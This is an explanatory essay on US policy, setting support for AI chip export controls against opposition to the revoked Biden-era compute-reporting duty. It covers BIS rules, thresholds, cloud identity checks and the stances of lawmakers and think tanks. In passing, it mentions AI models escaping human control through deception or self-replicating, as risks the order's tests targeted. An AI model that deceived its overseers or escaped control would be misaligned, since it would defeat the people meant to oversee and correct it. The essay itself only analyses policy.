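# Support for chip export controls alongside opposition to domestic compute oversight in the United States

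## Chip controls, compute reporting and the people who disagree about them

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government licence before they sell the most powerful AI chips to China. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order telling American companies to report their largest AI training runs and computing clusters to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department ran the chip controls and was also to run the reporting. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He kept the chip controls but later loosened them.

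Many politicians and analysts in Washington wanted roughly this result, with BIS keeping chips away from Chinese laboratories but not collecting forms from American ones. This seems odd at first, because an export control can forbid a sale and a reporting duty cannot. The sales are large. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter of 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The export controls are nonetheless in their fifth year, while the reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months.

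### What compute is and why governments regulate it

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many simple calculations at the same time, which is most of what training a model involves. Developers connect thousands of these chips into a cluster, usually inside one data centre. A company without a cluster can rent time on someone else's over the internet, which is called cloud access. This is a persistent problem for export law because a firm in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia without any chip entering China.

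Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually written as a power of ten because it is so large. Nvidia's H200 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run cluster gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. By a rough estimate, a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the Biden order's main duty began, would take 30,000 H200s a little over three months.

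Regulators like compute because it is easier to control than data and algorithms, which can be copied in seconds. Chips are physical objects that can be counted, and each has a buyer and a delivery address. Very few firms can make them. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that the chips contain billions of transistors and depend on a specialised kind of memory that is scarce. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the H200 for Nvidia. A rule that binds a handful of firms therefore reaches most of the world's supply. Governments can also see a computing cluster being built before anyone has trained the model that will run on it.

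The counting is still difficult. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described smuggling and cloud rental as working ways around the early controls. Its *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* put the number of restricted chips already in China at 40,000 to 50,000, which by the arithmetic above is enough for a very large training run.

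### Chip controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. Their stated purpose was to limit China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips with military uses (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). The rule covered chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. According to CSIS, BIS concluded that China could still use these to train models close to the leading edge. On 17 October 2023, BIS changed the criteria for restricting chips, tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment and added firms to its trade blacklist. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the new limits.

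In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing from China and similar countries to most of the world and covered model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) as well as chips. The rule sorted countries into tiers and exempted some two dozen close allies, including France, Germany and Japan, from the restrictions. Poland and Estonia were not exempt, although both belong to NATO, and Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) quotes one European official's response as "W.T.F." Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May BIS announced that it would drop the rule, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" in a statement that Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reproduces in part. The announcement was only a press release, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that Senator Elizabeth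 Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, later asked the government's auditors to decide whether the release itself counted as a rule. The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months.

The Trump administration stopped exports of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that America gains if China depends on American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the same argument on television, saying the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials took offence and steered their companies away from the H20.

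On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip, with a 25 per cent payment to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) made this policy on 13 January. BIS had in effect presumed that it would refuse applications, but would now judge them case by case. Applicants had to show that the exports would not leave American customers short, that the Chinese buyer screened its own users, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips. Hawks were furious. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing that the sales would "supercharge" China's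 military modernisation.

Chip deliveries to China have not matched what Washington permitted. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, and only because Beijing had begun to grant import licences case by case. Nvidia's $2.4 billion quarter followed. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that shipments had stopped, but gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne reported that around 600,000 H200s were by then in Hong Kong, awaiting an approval that Beijing had withheld.

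Two days later Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and a critic of the sales, published the licensing records of his own party's administration. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the tables date from May and are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many chips were delivered. Alibaba's licence alone covered 75,000 Nvidia chips. If those were H200s, together they could finish a 10^26 training run in under six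 weeks.

In the same week, BIS also tightened the rules on access to chips through the cloud. A regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026, and formally removed most of the defunct Diffusion Rule, requires exporters to get a licence to supply chips that they know will go into certain data centres anywhere in the world. These are data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand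 and Brazil, where Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips would be diverted elsewhere, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Data centres must check who their customers are and who owns them. Buyers with American headquarters don't need the licence in those five countries if the exporter files a report.

The November rule sets a compute threshold with customer checks and some reporting, and BIS runs it under a Republican president. The objection to the Biden order therefore cannot have been that BIS is unable to set such a threshold or ask who is using a data centre. The November rule includes these checks because of concern about Chinese customers, whereas the Biden order required information about American developers.

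### Who wants what

A China hawk is someone who sees China as the main strategic rival of the United States and favours firm measures to limit its power. Kuntz (2024), in *Who's Afraid of the PRC?*, traces the movement to years of Chinese espionage and theft of trade secrets, and then to the pandemic, when House Republicans set up a China Task Force. By January 2023 the House had a select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and hawkishness had become one of the few positions the two parties shared. Two years later the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, jointly urged the Commerce Department to go ahead with the Diffusion Rule. Hawks were split on domestic compute reporting, so neither man's view of it can be inferred from his support for the rule.

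Michael Kratsios belongs with the hawks who oppose domestic rules. In 2024, as an executive at the data company Scale AI, he endorsed what Kuntz describes as defensive export restrictions alongside government promotion of American AI overseas. He then became the White House's science and technology director and signed the AI Action Plan of July 2025, a plan to cut regulation at home and enforce chip controls more strictly abroad. Vice President JD Vance took a similar position in Paris in February 2025, when he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and promised to keep American chips from adversaries. People in this camp generally think that domestic rules slow the United States down in its competition with those adversaries.

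Other China hawks see the same rivalry as a reason for domestic oversight. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has proposed both a near-complete break with China in AI and mandatory federal testing of the most powerful American models. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican who left the Senate in January 2025, was no softer on China. In 2024 he joined three colleagues in proposing federal oversight of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

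Safety advocates want government action against severe risks from advanced AI, including misuse and loss of human control, and many of them firmly back export controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, campaigns for both tighter chip controls and domestic safeguards. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) covers a dispute in which he repeated this position. Amodei is an imperfect example of a safety advocate because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains from their shortage of chips, though his public case for the controls is based on safety as well as rivalry.

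Free-market critics dislike both kinds of rule. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas opposed the Biden order and also warned against "draconian restrictions" in the Diffusion Rule, as Semafor reported. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser in 2025, led what Phenomenal World calls the Big Tech camp, which regards export controls as largely ineffective and a source of lost income. Few of these critics would abolish the controls. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, has said that the most advanced chips should stay under control. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, co-signed Cruz's warning about the Diffusion Rule but doesn't fit this group. She had also sponsored a bill to put a federal AI safety institute into law, so she was less supportive of export rules than of domestic ones.

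Hawks and free-market critics argue mostly about whether selling China chips keeps it dependent on American suppliers. Huang says that cutting China off gives the Chinese firm Huawei a protected market. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks this misreads Beijing's strategy. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that China is buying the best foreign chips it can get while funding a domestic industry that it will build regardless. Bresnick cites reports that Huawei would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, equivalent to less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. The 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong fit his view better than Huang's, because a country that was becoming dependent would have let them in. They also complicate the hawks' case, because American controls were not the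 only limit on China's supply. For much of 2026, Beijing held back H200s that Washington was willing to sell. Bresnick claims only that the controls delay China, and he concedes that several military uses of AI, especially computer vision, can work without advanced chips.

### Why safety advocates joined the export-control cause

Safety advocates worried instead about models that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that could escape their developers' control, which would be dangerous whichever country trained them. If compute is the one ingredient that governments can physically withhold, chip controls limit how many organisations can build such models, and a smaller number of developers is easier to watch.

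Amodei argues that a comfortable American lead would act as a buffer, and that developers could use part of it to build powerful systems more carefully. A developer might delay a release for extra testing if its closest rival were two years behind, but not if the rival were two months behind. Export controls also help prepare for oversight, because an agency that licenses chips, tracks where they go and makes data centres identify their customers develops most of the skills it would need to oversee large training runs anywhere, including in the United States.

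Chip controls were also the policy available to safety advocates. Before 2025, advocates who went to Congress found members of both parties already convinced about the danger of Chinese access to chips but often puzzled by talk of loss of control. In January 2025 Amodei and Pottinger co-wrote a newspaper article defending the controls, which shows how close the causes of AI safety and restricting China's access to chips had grown.

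The two groups still had different aims, though. Hawks want the longest possible lead over China, while safety advocates who follow Amodei's reasoning want a lead so that American companies can give up some of it and still be ahead. This difference was easy to overlook while the question was whether to sell chips to Beijing. A reporting duty on American laboratories makes it obvious, because any delay or expense the duty causes reduces the lead.

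## What the revoked reporting duty required

In section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that they meant to. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

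Developers had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected both the weights and the training process. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Cluster owners had to report only that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had.

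Section 4.2 did not let the government block or delay a training run, and it did not require a company to fix a model that did badly in a test.

The Commerce Secretary was to decide which models and clusters were large enough to report, and to revise the criteria regularly. Until then, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered any cluster in a single data centre that had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second for AI training. The networking condition excluded data centres whose computers could not easily work together on one model.

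### The thresholds in chips and days

Nvidia's H100, the predecessor of the H200, is about as fast when it works with 16-bit numbers. At 10^15 operations a second each, the number of H100s needed to reach the cluster threshold is

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips.

At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. The time they need for a training run of 10^26 operations is

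10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

So a cluster just large enough to require reporting could complete a reportable training run in about a month. A smaller cluster could also complete such a run, but it would take longer. The 30,000 H200s in the earlier estimate fall well below the cluster threshold, but their owner would have had to report the three-month training run.

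The order did not specify how many bits each number should have, and this makes a large difference to the count. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, which take less circuitry to multiply. Nvidia also advertises a higher speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The number of chips that reaches 10^20 operations a second depends on which speed is used:

| Chip and type of arithmetic | Operations per second per chip | Chips needed |
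|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | about 1 × 10^15 | 100,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | about 2 × 10^15 | 50,000 |
| H100, 8-bit, sparse | about 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 |
| B200 (a later Nvidia chip), 4-bit | about 9 × 10^15 | 11,000 |

A company with 60,000 H100s and BIS could thus have disagreed about whether the company had anything to report. BIS later proposed to exclude sparse speeds and to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as chipmakers do, but it still did not specify the number of bits. The phrase "for AI training" would have ruled out arithmetic too imprecise for training, but developers have kept finding ways to train with numbers that have fewer bits.

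Export law avoids most of this problem because total processing performance, the measure in the November 2026 chip rule, accounts for the number of bits in each number. An H100 that works twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score at both lengths.

### One survey and one proposed rule

BIS first used the reporting power on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. It sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models, according to its later proposal in the Federal Register (2024). BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defence, though critics disputed that the law gave it this power. The act keeps companies' answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence.

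The survey used an existing BIS power in an unusual way. BIS had long surveyed industries that matter to the armed forces, and had studied the AI industry in 1994, as Bullock (2024) points out in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. Those studies usually produced a single report on the state of an industry. In September 2024, BIS proposed to collect information from AI companies indefinitely. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the January questionnaire as a pilot for the proposed collection.

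Under the proposed procedure, a company would email BIS by the middle of each January, April, July and October about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any new cluster above the threshold, that it planned in the following six months. BIS would then send questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days, which could be extended, to clarify one. A company that stopped doing reportable work would confirm this every quarter for seven quarters, and could then stop notifying BIS. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) gives the maximum penalty for failing to comply as a $10,000 fine or a year in prison.

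BIS also narrowed the definition of a cluster by raising the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. But it dropped the requirement that the machines stand in a single data centre, so a company could not have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between neighbouring buildings. The rule covered the foreign branches of American companies too. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

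BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, all of them wealthy technology firms, and noted that 10^26 operations was more than almost any model then in use had needed. It estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, this is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time, a trivial expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

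The estimate is only partly reassuring, because BIS had not said everything it would ask. Its questions had to cover the subjects in section 4.2 but "may not be limited to" them, and could extend to anything about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. Bullock regards this flexibility as a strength, since a government still learning about AI cannot know in advance what it will need to ask. A company's lawyers could reasonably disagree. Bullock reports that OpenAI asked BIS to limit itself to standardised questions about national security, and that Anthropic wanted reports twice a year instead of quarterly, with more time to answer. Neither company objected to mandatory reporting itself, which is fairly good evidence that the expected burden was tolerable, although both had already promised to share similar information voluntarily.

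BIS justified the rule mainly by the needs of the armed forces and their suppliers. It argued that the military would come to depend on these models, so the government had to know whether American companies were producing enough of them, how reliable they were and how well they could resist attack. BIS also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities that an enemy might use. The proposal did not mention a power to approve models, but Mayer Brown expected BIS to use the reports to decide whether AI needed further licensing controls. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* said the reports would give the government advance notice of activities whose export to China it might want to restrict.

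### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

Section 4.2 also covered companies that rent out computing power, but only when the customer was foreign. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the details in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a know-your-customer rule under which a company must establish who its customers are, as banks do.

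Trump first called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers in Executive Order 13984, which he signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose the checks because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could identify them. Biden's order added a duty to report foreign customers who were training large AI models.

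The proposed rule would have required American cloud companies to collect every new customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. The companies would have had to verify the identities of only their foreign customers, including the foreign owners of a customer company. They would have had to keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account. An American laboratory that rented a cluster would have been exempt from verification, but it would have had to report its own large training runs to BIS.

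The AI part of the rule would have given a cloud company 15 days to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, Biden's order counted a model as large enough if its training required more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster above the cluster threshold. The report would have named the customer and given the estimated number of operations, the start and finish dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the weights. It would also have listed any serious security breach involving the model's weights or code in the previous four years. In an example from BIS, an American company that invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits would have to report the deal if it had reason to believe the developer would use the credits to train such a model.

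Breaking the cloud rule carried far greater legal risk than ignoring the domestic one. The cloud rule relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions, and a wilful violation could bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

The rule's obvious weakness was that it bound only American providers. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that a malicious customer could go to a foreign cloud company outside BIS's jurisdiction. It urged the government to agree on common identity checks with allies and recommended that BIS use a compute threshold to define a large model.

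### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), where it is number 59 of 78 cancelled orders and memoranda. He gave no reason there specific to AI. He gave one three days later in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which called existing AI policies "barriers to American AI innovation". It told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

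Lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, writing in the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*, could not tell which of the actions already under way the revocation had stopped. It is clear from the texts, however, that the order's instruction to collect reports on large training runs and clusters lapsed on 20 January, along with its thresholds. The instruction to make cloud companies report foreign training runs lapsed the same day.

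BIS had never finished either of its proposed rules. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed the domestic reporting rule as unfinished in November 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* still listed the cloud rule as a proposal in March 2025. No company filed a quarterly report, so the domestic system that Republicans celebrated ending had in practice consisted of one questionnaire. Arguments over the full system's costs therefore rely on forecasts.

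The revocation did not repeal the Defense Production Act or cancel the 2012 order that had delegated its survey powers to the Commerce Department, so BIS lost its instruction to survey AI developers but kept the authority to do so. Executive Order 13984, Trump's own order on cloud customers, was not on the list of 78. The national emergency over cyberattacks that supported it also continued, according to Trump's March 2025 letter to Congress, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The Commerce Department could therefore still have finished the identity checks, but it no longer had a presidential order directing it to collect reports on AI training.

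### What export rules already demand

Companies that sell advanced chips abroad have long had heavier duties than the ones Trump abolished. The main differences are these:

| | Reporting duty on developers and cluster owners | Export rules for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | Not needed | Needed before a controlled shipment |
| Trigger | Size of a training run or cluster | Type of chip, destination, buyer and use |
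| Advance information | Plans for the next six months, every quarter | An application for each licence |
| Customers | No duty to check them | Exporter must look into warning signs about the buyer and the use |
| Information about the company's own models | Training plans, security measures and test results | Not normally part of a chip licence |
| Maximum criminal penalty | $10,000 fine or one year in prison | $1 million fine and 20 years in prison |

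On most of these points, the reporting duty was lighter than export controls. A chip exporter can lose a sale worth billions of dollars because BIS refuses a licence or takes months to decide. Exporters must keep their records for five years. Export rules also apply inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law can treat this as an export to the employee's home country, and the company may need a licence.

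Export rules also apply at a much smaller scale. The Biden order's cluster threshold of 100,000 chips was about 130 times the threshold in the November 2026 data-centre rule. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department had considered another export rule based on data-centre size. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes an early draft that linked licences to planned computing capacity, with one category for shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department withdrew the draft in March.

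The reporting duty was more demanding than export licensing in one respect. A chip exporter gives BIS information about a product, a buyer and a destination because it wants to make a particular sale. An AI developer would have had to disclose its plans and safety test results even if it had no foreign customers and sent nothing abroad. Someone can consistently accept a strict licence for sales to China and still object to this duty. But the objection has to be about the government's right to know what American companies do at home, because the paperwork for exports is more burdensome.

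Cloud access falls between the two kinds of rule. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS said that a company renting out computing power is not exporting anything, because it does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. BIS applied the same reasoning in a second opinion in January 2011, which said that cloud companies did not need export licences merely because foreign employees maintained their systems. As a result, a Chinese company could often rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. There were exceptions, such as when an American provider knew that it was supporting the development of weapons of mass destruction, but they did not cover ordinary commercial training.

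The federal government has mostly tried to close this gap by regulating the chips. The Diffusion Rule made cloud companies responsible for some customer checks. When BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, it issued guidance telling chip sellers to look more closely at cloud companies that showed warning signs, according to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*. The November 2026 rule also requires a licence to supply the chips, but does not settle whether renting them out is an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would apply export law to the rental itself.

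These measures don't give the government a list of the large models that foreign companies train on American clouds. The cloud rule of January 2024 would have provided that list within 15 days, with the customer's name and the size of each training run. Trump revoked Biden's order so that American developers would not have to report, but he also removed the instruction to collect this information about foreign developers.

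## Reasons given in testimony and public statements

The Trump administration explained the revocation of Biden's order in a White House fact sheet of 23 January 2025, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025). It objected to "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and to "engineered social agendas", but did not mention training runs, computing clusters or foreign cloud customers. Biden's order contained a great deal besides compute reporting. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, counted 136 reports, guidance documents and other tasks in it when he testified at a House Oversight Committee hearing in March 2024, *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). People who welcomed the revocation could have disliked any of these, so their approval is weak evidence that they opposed compute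 reporting in particular.

### Who took both positions

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, is the clearest example of an organization holding both positions. Its technology analyst Daniel Cochrane called Trump's actions "a good start to rolling back that dangerous framework" in the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025). He objected in particular to the government's dealings with developers before they released models. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump approved sales of the H200, Heritage's Jeff Smith wrote in The Daily Signal that the foundation had been "a strong supporter of export controls on advanced chip sales to China". Heritage's *Trump Must Protect American AI From China* also calls for strict security terms on chip sales to the Gulf states.

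Within the administration, Kratsios and Vance supported both export controls and domestic deregulation. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, praised Trump and Kratsios for repealing the order, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Enables Americans to Make the Best and Most of Themselves*. But Budd mainly argued that private companies should export more American technology, which is little evidence of his position on chip exports to China.

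Cruz does not fit the pattern. At the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* hearing in May 2025, he condemned both Biden's AI order and the Diffusion Rule, which restricted chip exports, as "busybody bureaucracy". He wanted to beat China by getting other countries, especially allies, to buy American.

The Republican Party (2024) promised in its election platform to repeal an order that "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". In the platform's trade chapter, it promised to end China's favoured trading status but did not mention chip exports. *An America First Federal AI Framework* (Mahmood and Burtell, 2025), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, praised him for revoking a "burdensome" order and did not discuss chip exports either.

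It is unclear how some of the best-known chip hawks view the revocation. Moolenaar presented a bill to restrict chip exports as "an America First Chip Policy in action", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Export Controls Backed by House After Trump-Xi Talks* (2025). Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act to stop smuggling, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes. Inferring either man's view of the revocation from these bills would be guesswork, as would assigning one to Jacob Helberg, a China hawk who joined the State Department in 2025.

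Several leading opponents of the order did not favor strict chip export controls. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified against the order in March 2024. His colleague Mark Dalton later said that lifting restrictions on more advanced Nvidia chips would bring a long-term strategic benefit, according to the institute's *Trump takes a new cut of American tech profits*.

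Statements like these show which reasons people were willing to defend in public, but they are poor evidence of motive because commercial interest, party loyalty and principle all favoured attacking the order. Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* described technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists working towards the same end. A statement is better evidence of motive when the speaker risks something by making it. Heritage called the H200 sales a "colossal mistake" just as a Republican president was approving them, which suggests real conviction about chips. Its support for the revocation is weaker evidence because Heritage risked nothing by expressing it.

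### Rivals and one's own companies

David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, has defended combining export controls with light regulation at home. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that free enterprise had never required the United States to sell its most sensitive technology to hostile powers. "We would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union," he said. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, similarly said that a country at war doesn't give its enemy its "best weapons and technologies" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

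Export controls deny chips to a rival, while domestic rules take up American companies' time and money. Anyone who wants the largest possible American lead therefore has a reason to support the controls and be suspicious of the rules. The two positions are compatible, but that doesn't mean a reporting requirement does any harm, and a government can restrict chip exports while also keeping track of computing power at home.

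Feith accepts some rules on American companies to counter security threats from China. He supports the Chip Security Act, which would make chipmakers build in measures to detect smuggling. He also wants the Commerce Department to protect American data centres from Chinese-made transformers, servers and other equipment that someone could sabotage remotely. He described Mythos, a powerful model made by the American company Anthropic, as a warning of what AI could do in cyberattacks, but his recommendations include no way for the government to learn about the next such model before its developer announces it.

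### Whether China runs free

Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the March 2024 hearing, said the greatest security risk in AI was losing the lead to China. She feared mandatory disclosure would scare off new developers or drive them abroad. Thierer pointed out that nothing in Biden's order applied in China, and Mace added that other countries "can do whatever they want".

Chilson said reporting might slow American companies because a developer near the threshold could keep its models small to avoid the duty, or move to a country that was recruiting AI firms with promises of lighter regulation. Neither seems likely for a duty of the size BIS later proposed. A developer that kept its models small would give up a better model to save about two months of one employee's time, and opening a foreign branch would not have helped because the proposal covered foreign branches too.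 However, Chilson spoke six months before BIS published the proposal and could not have known how light the paperwork would be. His worry about what else BIS might ask was more reasonable.

Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' only witness, replied that clear rules would give companies certainty. She argued that the United States had stood back while 5G mobile networks were developed and then had to catch up with China. The comparison gives her argument little support because it concerns building networks and doesn't show whether disclosure makes a laboratory more competitive.

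A better reply is that China regulates AI too. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) trace its rules from recommendation algorithms in 2021 to synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it can offer a generative AI service to the public. Companies had done this for more than 700 large models by the end of 2025, and their products must display the filing numbers.

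China's pre-release review is stricter than Biden's reporting requirement, which set no conditions on a model's release. It disproves the claim that Chinese developers can do whatever they want. It also shows that a country can review models before release and still have a fast-moving AI industry, which is Graylin and Rosenwasser's main conclusion.

The filing system does not show that China has an equivalent of compute reporting. Chinese companies have to file when they offer a service to the public, regardless of the size of the training run, so a model that a laboratory keeps for its own use or builds for the army may never be filed. The system is also partly meant to control the political content of models' output. A count of 700 filings doesn't show whether officials learn about training plans or test for help with biological weapons, or how much the reviews burden developers. If the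 reviews slow Chinese developers down, a China hawk could answer that America should use that advantage instead of copying the rules.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that China cannot be racing at full speed, because Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying H200s that were better than the domestic alternatives. Feith offers explanations consistent with a race. Beijing may want to build up Huawei, or it may be holding out for Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips. Chinese companies may also already be getting better chips through smuggling and foreign data centres. He cites a median estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. If that estimate is roughly right, China gave up less by turning down the H200 than it appears.

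### What the Defense Production Act allows

Republicans made the legal objection first and most often. In December 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, complained that Biden was using emergency powers to regulate AI developers but not to speed up permits for chip factories, Axios reported. A month later Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Politico that there was "not a national emergency" on AI. In February 2024 twenty state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, wrote to the Commerce Department. According to Reyes's summary, they argued that the Defense Production Act lets a president order the production of materials for defence but not supervise the development of a new technology.

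Chilson made this argument more fully at the March hearing. He said the act exists to protect the supply of things the country needs for defence, but American companies led the world in AI and nothing threatened that supply. Even if there had been a threat, he said, the reporting duty would not have increased production. He also argued that a president could not use the act to move before Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills. When Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked what goods the order required companies to produce, Chilson answered that it required documents full of sensitive information.

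Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, supports this reading with the act's history. Congress passed it in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Later presidents used it for the Alaska oil pipeline, synthetic fuels, military electronics and Covid vaccines, all physical things in short supply or urgent demand. She thinks Trump stretched the act when he used it to keep meat-processing plants open in 2020, and that Biden did the same when he used it for baby formula.

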